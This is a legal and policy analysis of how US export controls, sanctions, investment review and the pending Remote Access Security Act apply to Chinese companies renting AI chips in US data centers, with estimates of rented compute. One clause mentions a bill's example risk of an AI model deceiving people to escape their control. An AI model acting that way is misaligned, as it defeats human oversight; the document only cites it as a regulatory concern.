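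BIS applied a condition to all three activities, including support: the provider must know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Without that condition, the passage on support would seem to cover any training for a company headquartered in China. The underlying regulation, section 744.6, supports reading the passage with the condition, because it restricts support for listed purposes rather than for Chinese companies as such.

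Suppose the Beijing parent wants to rent 2,000 chips in Texas to train a model that finds ships in satellite images. It gives the provider project documents that name a Chinese naval intelligence unit as the model's buyer. The provider would need a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The provider would still need the license if the Delaware subsidiary signed the contract, because the restriction depends on the use.

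Now suppose the parent rents 10,000 chips to train a chatbot to sell to the public. The provider knows that AI can help with weapons and that the Chinese military buys commercial software, but it has no sign that this model is meant for a listed use. The provider does not need a license, even though this rental is five times as large.

The case is harder if the provider reads, halfway through the rental, that the parent has won a contract from a military intelligence unit. BIS warned in the guidance that companies may not "self-blind" to avoid license requirements, so before continuing the rental, the provider would need to find out whether the parent was using the rented chips for that contract.

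The guidance has some effect even though it is not a regulation. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that such guidance gives companies "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. A provider can no longer easily claim that it never considered that AI training could aid weapons work. But general awareness of that risk is very different from knowing that a particular customer will probably use a model for weapons work.

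BIS also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support these ends, even if they had not violated the EAR. A listing would not by itself stop the Beijing parent from renting chips in Texas.

The guidance leaves most of the gap open because commercial training is not a listed end use, and a military project could look much like the chatbot if its managers hid its purpose.

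### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law behind most US sanctions, is much broader. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The president can then regulate or prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, if the property or the person dealing in it is under US jurisdiction.

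Property in this sense includes contracts, and Treasury's sanctions regulations also treat services as property. The Beijing parent's contract to rent chips in Texas therefore clearly counts. The government would not have to show that a chip, program or file had left the country.

The contract belongs to the American subsidiary, but the foreign parent has an interest in that subsidiary. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court in Chicago let the government freeze the assets of an Illinois charity under IEEPA. It reasoned that foreigners could have a beneficial interest in property that an American corporation legally owned. The government would have a good argument that IEEPA covers a wholly owned subsidiary too.

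IEEPA has an exception for "information or informational materials". In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to forbid American companies from providing internet hosting and other services to TikTok, a Chinese-owned company. Federal courts in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions, in large part because of this exception. A company facing a ban on chip rentals could make a similar argument, especially if it planned to publish its model. Its case would probably be weaker than TikTok's, because training a model is further from distributing speech than hosting people's videos is.

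IEEPA could therefore reach most rentals by Chinese companies or their US subsidiaries, but it restricts nothing until the president uses it. The order that deals most directly with US cloud providers was a response to hacking.

### Executive Order 13984 and the proposal to identify customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers were renting American servers for attacks, then switching servers before investigators could identify the hackers. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added reports on foreigners' large AI training runs to the planned requirements.

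BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules to carry out both orders. The proposal covered IaaS products that let a customer run software that is "not predefined", including whole machines reserved for one customer, so it covered rentals of AI chips. The rules would have applied to any US person offering these products, including American resellers, but not to the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies.

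Each provider would have had to write a customer identification program. The provider would collect every prospective customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, then work out which customers were foreign and verify who they were. The provider would also have to set out in the program what it would do when verification failed, such as whether to refuse the account. BIS left out national identification numbers because it considered checking them too burdensome.

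The Delaware subsidiary is a US person, so it would not have been a foreign customer. But the provider would have collected information about the subsidiary's beneficial owners, the individuals who have "substantial control" of it or own at least 25% of it. If a founder in Beijing held 40% of the subsidiary through the parent, the provider would have had to consider that founder a foreign beneficial owner.

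It is less clear how much checking the provider would then have to do. In one passage of the introduction, BIS would have required providers to verify all foreign beneficial owners. In another, it excused accounts opened by a US person unless a foreign beneficial owner "is added" later, so someone who had owned the company from the start might not be checked. The system was built to find individual hackers and would be poorly suited to finding corporate parents. A parent with widely spread shares might have no individual who owns more than 25%, and BIS was still asking the public how to define "substantial control."

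The second part of the proposal would have required a provider to report its dealings with a foreign person if they led to the training of a large AI model useful for cyberattacks, or "could result" in such training (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*). The words "could result" mean the duty could arise before training began. The Beijing parent is a foreign person, so a provider could have had to report renting chips to it directly. Rentals to the subsidiary could have fallen outside the duty when it trained a model for itself, but it is less clear whether they would have when it trained one for its parent.

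BIS left the technical threshold for later. Until the Commerce Department set one, the threshold under Executive Order 14110 was a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. An Nvidia GB200 chip can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a customer would have needed roughly 40,000 of them to reach that peak, and a rental of 10,000 would have fallen short.

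Through these duties, the government would have learned who was renting, but they would not have stopped anyone. The proposal's "special measures" could have stopped a rental. If the Commerce Department found that a significant number of people in a foreign country were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, it could prohibit accounts held by or on behalf of foreign persons there. It could also act against individual foreign persons with a record of such activity. A finding about China could in principle have barred the Beijing parent from renting, and perhaps the subsidiary when it rented for the parent. But the finding would have to be about malicious cyber activity, and training a powerful model would not be enough to support it.

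Many commenters on an earlier notice, in 2021, supported keeping records on customers, but some doubted that verification would catch skilled hackers. Others feared that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies. In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but thought the proposed measures would be ineffective. The doubt about verification applies less to AI training. A hacker can rent a few cheap servers for a short time under a false name, but a company reserving thousands of chips for a year has to negotiate a contract and pay a very large bill.

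The comment period ended on April 29, 2024. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. BIS does not appear to have issued a final rule since. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, which removed the basis the proposal had cited for training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, but it only directs the Commerce Department to write rules. Without a final rule, the Texas provider has no duty under the proposal to verify or report anyone.

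### Treasury sanctions

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control already regulates services directly, mostly under IEEPA. When it blocks a company, US persons generally may not provide that company with goods, money or services, including computing. It also treats any company at least 50% owned by blocked persons as blocked, wherever it is incorporated. If Treasury blocked the Beijing parent, the provider would have to stop serving both the parent and its Delaware subsidiary.

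Most Chinese AI companies are not blocked. Morgan Lewis noted in February 2026 that there were no comprehensive sanctions on Chinese access to data centers. Treasury keeps a separate list of companies it links to China's military and surveillance industries, but that list restricts trading in their securities, not selling them services. Blocking a large technology company only to stop it from renting chips would be drastic, because it would also freeze the company's US assets and end nearly all its business with Americans.

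Treasury used a narrower method against Russia. On June 12, 2024, it prohibited supplying certain information technology services to anyone located in Russia, effective September 12. The ban covered consulting and design, as well as support and cloud-based services for software used to manage a company or to design and manufacture products. It applied to services supplied from the United States or by US persons anywhere.

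Suppose a Russian engineering firm wanted to use a design program running on a server in Texas. BIS had reasoned in its 2014 letter that such remote use was not an export of the software. Treasury did not need to dispute that, because its ban regulated the supply of the service. The ban is good evidence that the government can restrict a cloud service without treating it as the export of an item.

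The Russian ban did not cover computing power for AI training, but Treasury could issue a similarly worded restriction on China, with a threshold for the amount of computing. Treasury would first need an executive order covering China. President Biden declared an emergency in August 2023 over China's progress in sensitive technologies, including AI, and used it to restrict American investment there. A new order could build on that declaration.

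Whether such a ban covered the subsidiary would depend on what the subsidiary did with the chips. Treasury's guidance on services to Russia allowed Americans to serve Russian-owned companies in other countries, as long as they were not indirectly serving someone in Russia. Under the same approach, the provider could not rent the Texas chips directly to the Beijing parent. It could rent them to the subsidiary for work in the United States, but not if it knew the subsidiary was passing the login to engineers in Beijing.

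### Arms rules on defense services

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations control exports of weapons and "defense services". A defense service includes helping a foreign person design, produce, operate or repair a defense article, which means military equipment or related technical data on the US Munitions List. Performing a defense service for a foreign person's benefit is an export "whether in the United States or abroad".

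Commercial AI chips are not on the munitions list, and renting them out for a chatbot doesn't help anyone with military equipment. But if the provider's engineers helped the Beijing team adapt missile guidance software to the chips, that would be a defense service, and the State Department has a policy of denying licenses for China. Providing computing power without technical help is less clearly a defense service.

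A Delaware subsidiary is not a foreign person under these rules. But if the provider's engineers helped the subsidiary with the same missile software, they could still be performing a defense service for the benefit of its Beijing parent. BIS's restrictions in section 744.6 do not apply when another agency requires a license, so the provider would apply to the State Department for one.

The arms rules have not covered ordinary rentals because those rules require a connection with military equipment. Putting AI chips on the munitions list would create that connection, but arms licensing would then apply to chip exports even to America's closest allies. That makes the list poorly suited to chips with a large civilian market.

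### Reviews of technology transactions

The Commerce Department can also prohibit transactions in information and communications technology and services. President Trump created this power in May 2019 with Executive Order 13873, which relies on IEEPA, and BIS has administered it since 2022. It covers technology and services designed, made or supplied by companies that a "foreign adversary", such as China, owns, controls or directs. To prohibit a transaction, the department must also find that it poses an undue or unacceptable risk.

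The department used the power in June 2024 to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. The ban also covered Kaspersky's American subsidiary, so a foreign company can't avoid the power by incorporating a subsidiary in Delaware. If the subsidiary in the Texas example opened its own cloud business and rented servers to Americans, the department could review those transactions.

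This power applies poorly to the usual rental because it targets dangerous suppliers. When the Texas provider rents chips to the subsidiary, the supplier is American and the Chinese-owned company is the customer. Chinese-made parts in a data center may raise questions under these rules, but the customer's access to the chips generally does not.

The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) tells developers to consider, also addresses a different risk by limiting Chinese access to large collections of sensitive data about Americans. A customer that brings its own training data and rents only processors does not get access to such data through the rental.

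### Foreign-investment review and newly built data centers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. The president can block a deal or order the buyer to sell what it bought. If the Delaware subsidiary bought the Texas provider, CFIUS could review the purchase because the subsidiary is foreign under the committee's control test. CFIUS could also review some smaller investments that gave the subsidiary special rights or access at a company with critical technology, infrastructure or sensitive data.

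A customer who pays for computing time gets no shares in the provider and no seat on its board, so there is normally no investment for CFIUS to review.

It is less clear whether CFIUS could review a data center built from nothing. Its main jurisdiction covers foreign control of an existing US business. Its regulations give the example of a foreign company that arranges financing, builds a plant, hires staff and buys the technology it needs. The company has not acquired a US business, so this "greenfield" investment is not a covered transaction. On that reasoning, the subsidiary could build a data center in Texas and equip it with chips without a review. If it instead bought a half-finished project that already had staff, contracts and permits, it might be acquiring a US business.

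CFIUS can review a new data center because of its location, even when the business itself would not be reviewable. Since 2020 it has had separate jurisdiction over foreigners' purchases and leases of real estate near certain military sites and in certain ports. WilmerHale advises developers to check how close a site is to listed installations and, separately, whether the business has infrastructure functions, such as hosting a landing point for undersea cables, that make foreign investment reviewable.

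In May 2024 President Biden used the real estate power against MineOne, a company majority-owned by Chinese nationals. MineOne had bought land within a mile of an Air Force base in Wyoming that houses nuclear missiles, and had installed cryptocurrency mining equipment on the land. Biden's order required the company to sell the land and remove the equipment. An AI data center on the same land would raise similar concerns about spying, but one far from any sensitive site might not fall under the real estate rules.

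The Trump administration said in February 2025 that it would seek stronger powers over greenfield investments, particularly to limit foreign adversaries' access to American AI. Even if those powers covered every new Chinese-owned data center, they would not reach a company that rents chips in a data center someone else owns. The real estate rules do not reach a cloud customer either, because they apply only if the foreign person gets at least three of four rights over a property (to enter it, exclude others, develop it and attach structures to it), and a cloud customer gets none of these.

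## Proposals to make remote access itself a controlled event

No federal agency currently uses its powers to restrict ordinary commercial rentals of chips in Texas. Two bills in Congress, both called the Remote Access Security Act (RASA), would let BIS do so by adding remote access to the events it can control under ECRA, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bills define remote access differently, and each would still leave a Chinese company some way to use the Texas chips.

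### The House and Senate texts

The House passed an earlier version of RASA in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it as H.R. 2683 in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced their own version, S. 3519, in December 2025.

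The House text of the *Remote Access Security Act*, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item under US jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service", from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition also requires the Commerce Secretary to determine that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. Logging in to a chip would therefore not count as remote access until the secretary had made that determination.

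Most of the bill's other clauses add the new term where ECRA already lists exports, reexports and in-country transfers, including in the sections on licensing and penalties.

The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) is narrower on almost every point:

| Element | H.R. 2683 (House) | S. 3519 (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the control list |
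| Persons | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| Connection | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| Risk finding | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Cloud infrastructure | No definition | The government's standard definition of IaaS |
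| Expiry | None | After ten years |

A foreign person of concern is the government of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, a company located or headquartered in one of those countries, or a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The term also covers people subject to those governments' jurisdiction.

The difference in items doesn't matter for AI chips, which are on the control list, but the difference in risk findings might. The Senate bill gives examples of serious risks, such as training a model that makes it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction, or one that deceives people to escape their control. The phrase "has demonstrated" seems to require existing evidence, which the secretary may not have for a new chip. It is also unclear whether the secretary would make one finding for a whole class of chips or a separate one for each customer's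 use. If one finding is enough, the requirement is much less of an obstacle.

Neither bill would itself require anyone to get a license. Latham & Watkins points out that BIS would still have to write regulations specifying the items, the license requirements and the review policy.

### Applying the bills to the Texas rentals

Both bills cover chips in Texas, which are under US jurisdiction. Whether they cover a particular rental depends on who uses the chips, from where, and through what kind of service. The table shows whether BIS could regulate the access if the secretary had made the necessary finding. "American engineers" here means US citizens.

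| Who uses the Texas chips | H.R. 2683 | S. 3519 |
|---|---|---|
| The Beijing parent rents them directly, transaction (d) | Yes | Yes |
| The Delaware subsidiary rents them, transaction (c), and its American engineers work in California | No | No |
| The subsidiary rents them, and its Chinese engineers on work visas use them from California | Yes | No |
| The subsidiary rents them, and its American engineers use them from Beijing | Probably not | Yes |
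| The subsidiary rents them and gives the login to the parent's engineers in Beijing | Yes | Yes |
| The parent trains a model from Beijing on a managed platform, without controlling the servers | Yes | No |

The House bill uses ECRA's existing definition of a foreign person, which excludes the subsidiary because it is incorporated in Delaware. But the bill also applies to individuals. An engineer who is a Chinese citizen on a work visa is a foreign person, so BIS could regulate that engineer's use of the Texas chips from an office in California.

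The Senate bill covers the subsidiary because its ultimate parent is in Beijing. The bill gives "foreign person of concern" its own complete definition, so the subsidiary's lawyers could argue only weakly that such a person must also be a "foreign person" in ECRA's ordinary sense. The phrase "from a location outside the United States" protects the subsidiary better, because it excludes all of its staff in California, whatever their citizenship.

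Both bills therefore leave a gap for a subsidiary that employs Americans in the United States. The parent could email its training code to California, where the subsidiary's engineers would run it on the Texas chips and send back the finished weights. If the engineers only typed commands sent from Beijing, BIS might argue that the parent was using the chips through them. BIS would have a much weaker case if the engineers ran the project themselves.

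Congress could close this gap by combining the Senate bill's definition of persons with the House bill's rule on location. BIS could then regulate access by any company with a Chinese ultimate parent from any location other than that of the chips. The combined wording would still not cover sales. Such a company could buy chips in Texas and use them on site, because that access would not be remote.

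If the subsidiary owned the chips and its parent's engineers logged in from Beijing, the House bill would cover their access because it includes any network connection. The Senate bill requires a cloud infrastructure service, and a company's own servers less clearly qualify. BIS could argue that they do, because the government's standard definitions include "private clouds", which a single organization may own and run for itself.

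Both bills cover the access when the subsidiary rents chips and passes the login to Beijing, but it is less clear who would be responsible. The Senate bill regulates the "provision of remote access", so the subsidiary would be an obvious applicant for the license. The House bill mainly describes the foreign user's access, though its licensing and penalty clauses also mention providing it.

The House definition also refers to access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) takes this to require at least negligence about whether someone is accessing the item remotely. On that reading, a provider that carefully checked the subsidiary and was deceived might be safe, while one that ignored months of logins from Beijing might not. But grammatically the phrase describes the foreign person's access, and a person who logs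 in to train a model nearly always does so on purpose. BIS would need to clarify whose state of mind counts.

RASA's sponsors have mostly talked about data centers abroad. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese firm renting advanced chips "in an overseas datacenter", and a cosponsor used the same example in the House debate. These statements don't narrow the bill's text, but they suggest that BIS might apply its new power to rentals abroad first. Section 744.24 has covered many large rentals abroad since November 2026, so rentals in the United States now make up a larger share of what RASA would add.

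### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Neither bill had become law as of December 9, 2026. The House bill's latest step was referral to the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Remote Access Security Act*. S. 3519 went to the same committee in December 2025, and at the end of July Freshfields described it as still awaiting a Senate vote. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

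Congress may address remote access sooner, in its annual defense bill. In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversary nations, according to Lawfare. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the act into the Senate's defense bill in July (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to include it in the final package. The measure also includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote access to chips in overseas data centers, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

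A senior House Republican released the text of the package on December 8, and the House could vote on it that week. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who has campaigned for RASA, said the package would require the Commerce Department to make remote access to AI chips subject to a license (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). That requirement would be stronger than RASA, which only allows the department to act.

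That requirement would affect a rental in Texas only if it covered chips inside the United States. McGuire's summary doesn't mention where the chips are, while Faisal describes the target as overseas data centers. If Faisal is right, the provision would largely overlap with the November rule and would not apply to the Texas rentals.

### The Cloud Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries, according to *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). Providers that report suspicions take a legal risk because they generally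 may not give customers' content or records to the government. The sponsors appear to be referring to restrictions in the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 privacy law that already allows such disclosures in emergencies and a few other situations.

The sponsors describe the bill differently. Gottheimer says it gives companies "legal clarity" to report bad actors. Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) that it "will require" cloud platforms to protect their products by verifying who their users are. Both offices otherwise describe only a permission to report, not a requirement to verify users.

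The bill is aimed partly at computing inside the United States, since Moolenaar accuses China of seeking "backdoor access to U.S. data centers". But it does not cover sales, so the subsidiary could still buy chips in Texas without a license. It could also still rent them.

If the provider noticed that the subsidiary's account was always in use from Beijing and suspected misuse, the bill would let it tell the Commerce Department. The department might then learn that the parent was working for a military intelligence unit. Supporting that work already requires a license. If the parent was only training a shopping assistant, the rental would still be lawful. The bill would help the department enforce existing restrictions without closing the gap for ordinary commercial use.

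### Whether BIS could reinterpret "export"

BIS might not need to wait for Congress if the word "export" in ECRA already covers remote use. It would still have to amend the EAR, because the EAR's definition of "export" is a complete list that doesn't include remote use. For example, BIS could add that giving a Chinese company control of an advanced chip over a network counts as exporting the chip to China.

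The best textual argument for such a clause is that ECRA's definition of "export" is open-ended, and BIS's spacecraft clause already covers acts that the definition doesn't list.

BIS could also argue that its cloud rules already depend on access. Since 2016, according to Latham & Watkins, a company that stores controlled technology on a foreign server has not exported it if the data is unclassified, properly encrypted end to end, and not deliberately stored in a Country Group D:5 country. The export happens only when the company gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the data. BIS could say that if access matters more than location for a design file, the same should be true of a chip. Jensen Huang gave this argument some support on December 3 when he told senators that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and physically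 possessing them, Rogelberg reports.

The comparison with encrypted files doesn't work well. Someone who can read a design file has the information and can keep it, but someone who runs a program on a chip doesn't get the chip. BIS would still have to explain what had left the country and why Congress limited releases inside the United States to technology and source code.

Supporters of RASA disagree about how much power BIS already has. McCormick says that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when bad actors train models on chips under US jurisdiction. In a February letter to senators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) says only that ECRA "does not explicitly authorize" BIS to regulate remote access, which leaves open the possibility of an implied power. Neither statement would settle the matter, because courts usually give little weight to what later members of Congress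 say about an earlier law, or to bills that never passed.

If Congress enacted S. 3519 as written, the bill would carry much more weight, because companies could argue that Congress had given BIS power over IaaS used from abroad and deliberately withheld the rest. The narrower bill could therefore make it harder for BIS to reinterpret "export" to cover the subsidiary's staff in California.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a license to export, reexport or transfer two of its models to foreign nationals anywhere. The department's letter described an export as "sending or taking" a model out of the country "in any manner", but it was unclear whether this included a foreigner typing questions into a model that stayed on a US server. Anthropic seems to have assumed that it did, because it temporarily shut off access for users. *Remote Access Security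 Act (RASA)*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), discusses the episode.

The episode is weak evidence for a broad reading of ECRA. A company facing large penalties may obey a legally doubtful order to be safe, and the letter relied on rules about military intelligence, not a general power over remote use. Still, the episode suggests that the government can sometimes get the result it wants without establishing that it has the legal authority.

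### Court review and the older opinions

A company would have trouble challenging a new definition of "export" in court. The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets companies sue over rules that are unreasonable or poorly explained, but 50 U.S.C. 4821 exempts BIS's work under ECRA from most of that act. A provider therefore could not bring the usual suit claiming that BIS had changed its position without a good reason.

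The exemption does not give BIS powers that ECRA withholds. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court in Washington reviewed an export penalty, even though an older export law restricted such suits, because the challenger claimed that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. But in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said such claims rarely succeed, because the challenger must show that the agency went entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition. A provider would struggle to show this, since ECRA's definition is open-ended and nothing in it expressly forbids BIS from regulating remote use.

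In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. That would normally help a company challenging BIS. However, the Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, so the government could argue that the ruling doesn't apply to ECRA.

A provider would have a better chance as a defendant in a criminal case, because courts decide for themselves what a criminal law means and tend to resolve serious doubt in the defendant's favor. But few executives would risk prison to challenge a definition in court, so providers might obey even a legally weak reinterpretation.

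The advisory opinions of 2009 to 2014 would not prevent BIS from changing its position. Latham & Watkins note that the opinions deal mainly with providers and were never meant to be a full set of rules for cloud computing. BIS could withdraw them, but it would have trouble punishing companies for rentals they made while relying on them.

The opinions would still count against BIS if a court interpreted the statute. When Congress passed ECRA in 2018, BIS had been saying for nine years that selling computing capacity was a service, and Congress adopted a definition of "export" very close to the one in the regulations. A judge might infer that Congress accepted BIS's understanding of "export". That inference is only moderately strong, because there is little sign that members of Congress knew about the opinions.

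Overall, the text suggests that BIS needs new legislation to treat remote use of a chip as an export. Under existing law, BIS could more safely restore the license requirement for exporting the weights of powerful models, but this would not affect a customer that left its model running in Texas.

### Criticisms of the bills

The main criticism of the House bill is its breadth. Suppose a German researcher at a university in Boston analyzes weather data on an ordinary server across town. The researcher is a foreign person connecting over a network to a server that is subject to US jurisdiction. If the Commerce Secretary decided that such use could pose a serious risk, BIS could require a license for it. No secretary is likely to do this, but the bill leaves the decision to the secretary's judgment, and courts would have little power to review it.

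Supporters reply that RASA "does not create new export restrictions or impose new controls", as the letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it. This is true of both bills, but the objection is about what BIS could do later. Both bills require the department to tell Congress about planned regulations, which gives members a chance to object, though under the House bill BIS doesn't need the committees' approval.

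The bill the House passed covers foreign persons from every country, including close allies, but at least one supporter described it as narrower. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, told the House that it covered "foreign persons of concern" from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, which is the Senate's definition.

The bills would also cost companies money. Latham & Watkins advises cloud companies to consider checking customers' locations and internet addresses, managing their identities and logging who uses which resources. Customers may need a backup plan in case they lose access while BIS considers a license application. A company three months into a training run could lose much of the run's value if it had to stop and wait. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bills, supports know-your-customer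 requirements, including identity checks, as part of the solution. The Senate bill would require a public report within a year on how to reduce compliance costs and speed up licensing.

Foreign customers might respond by leaving American cloud companies. The Senate bill would require the department to tell Congress how new regulations could affect the US cloud industry's competitiveness. Moving to a foreign provider would not necessarily help a Chinese customer, because both bills apply based on the chip, whatever the provider's nationality. A Japanese company renting out Nvidia chips would be covered, though one using chips made without US technology might not be. Customers from allied countries have more reason to worry about the House bill, since the Senate bill would apply to them only if they have a connection to one of the four named countries.

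Supporters argue that unrestricted rentals also take business from American companies. According to the letter to senators, Tencent got access to 15,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider, and Chinese developers that train on American hardware compete with US AI companies around the world. Besides deciding how to draft the bill, lawmakers would have to weigh those harms against the cloud revenue lost by restricting rentals.

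IAPS criticizes the Senate bill as too narrow. The bill covers IaaS, where the customer controls rented servers, but not platform as a service, where the provider manages the servers and gives the customer tools for building and running software. A Chinese company could upload its data to a managed training service in Texas and get much the same model as it would by renting the servers. Providers would also have a reason to offer managed services instead, because the bill wouldn't cover those customers.

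IAPS therefore recommends adding platform services to the definition, including any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The proposal would keep the Senate bill's limit to items on the control list, so BIS would not gain power over remote use of ordinary computers. The change would cover the managed platform in the Texas example but not the subsidiary's engineers in California, because the Senate bill would still apply only to users outside the United States.

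The word "operate" could extend the recommended definition beyond training. A customer that rents a platform to run its own chatbot operates a model, and arguably a customer that sends questions to someone else's model does too. IAPS treats finished applications as a separate category, software as a service, which the House bill appears to include. Including it would give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS doesn't consider this a reason to leave software services out. It suggests that Congress could instead specify what BIS may and may not control, which would reduce the government's need to stretch other rules, as it may have done with Anthropic.

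## How much US-located computing Chinese companies rent, and whether to restrict it

US cloud providers do not have to report how much computing they rent to Chinese companies, so all published numbers are outsiders' estimates. The best available estimate suggests that Chinese companies rent far fewer chips in the United States than in other countries, but still enough to train very large models.

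### Estimates of the total

The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group that Konstantin Pilz founded, estimated in December 2026 that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from US data centers. Rogelberg reports that the center attributes most of that share to ByteDance. The center expects ByteDance to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips from US providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. The Blackwell generation includes the B200 and the GB300.

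A range that wide makes the 13% less firm than it looks. If ByteDance's 60,000 chips are more than half of the US total, that total is between 60,000 and 120,000, and Chinese companies rent roughly 400,000 to 800,000 elsewhere. With the same number elsewhere, the US share would be below 10% if ByteDance rented only 10,000 chips, and between about a quarter and a third if it rented 200,000. (This arithmetic assumes that the center's figures use the same date and the same units.)

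ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes one common way to make such estimates. An analyst adds the chips inside China to those that Chinese companies can reach remotely, and converts the total into "H100-equivalents" by comparing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers with that of Nvidia's H100. One top Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores differences in memory and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

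Rented chips are especially hard to count because they belong to the provider, and public records often don't name the customer. ByteDance got access to more than 2,000 B200 chips in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company, according to Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. ByteDance signed the contract through its Singapore subsidiary, Spring. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, but Nscale's filings for a US stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly.

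The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese investment in the use of US data centers to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, according to Rogelberg. That seems high next to the center's estimate. Tencent's deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 chips was worth $1.2 billion, or $80,000 per chip (Tan 2026, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*). At that price, 60,000 chips would cost about $4.8 billion, and even 200,000 would cost only $16 billion.

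The two estimates may cover different things. Contracts vary in length, and the dollar figure could include ordinary servers or data centers that Chinese companies build for themselves. The dollar figure is therefore weak evidence that Chinese AI developers rent hundreds of thousands of chips in the United States.

Tan, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found solid evidence in May 2026 that Chinese companies rent chips in third countries. Tan wrote only that rentals inside the United States were "probably also happening". The center has since estimated the scale of these US rentals, but its estimate is very uncertain.

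### Serving American users and training models

ByteDance has used American cloud companies for years. In June 2022 TikTok said it was sending all its US users' traffic through Oracle's cloud. In June 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's advanced AI chips from Oracle in the United States. These reports illustrate two reasons for renting there, which are to serve US users and to get access to advanced chips. Both are too old to show what ByteDance rents now, especially since it has given up majority ownership of TikTok's US business.

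A video app has to pick the next clip within a fraction of a second, so its operator wants servers near its viewers. Training a language model can take weeks and doesn't require quick responses to users, so it can run wherever there are enough chips and electricity. Some of ByteDance's chips may therefore be in the United States only to serve its users there.

How Chinese companies use the chips they rent matters a lot for policy. Suppose ByteDance rents 60,000 chips, using 40,000 to rank videos and answer questions for Americans and the other 20,000 to help build new models. Banning the whole rental would disrupt services for American users without slowing Chinese AI research much more than a ban on the 20,000 would.

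But a company can move chips from one job to the other. Fewer people watch videos at four in the morning, so the company could use the idle chips for experiments until viewing picks up again. BIS faced the same difficulty abroad when it excluded recommender systems from its November rule, and a restriction on US rentals would need a similar distinction.

### Whether the November rule will move demand to the United States

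Tan predicted that if the government restricted only foreign data centers, Chinese companies would consider renting in the United States instead. BIS imposed almost exactly that restriction six months later.

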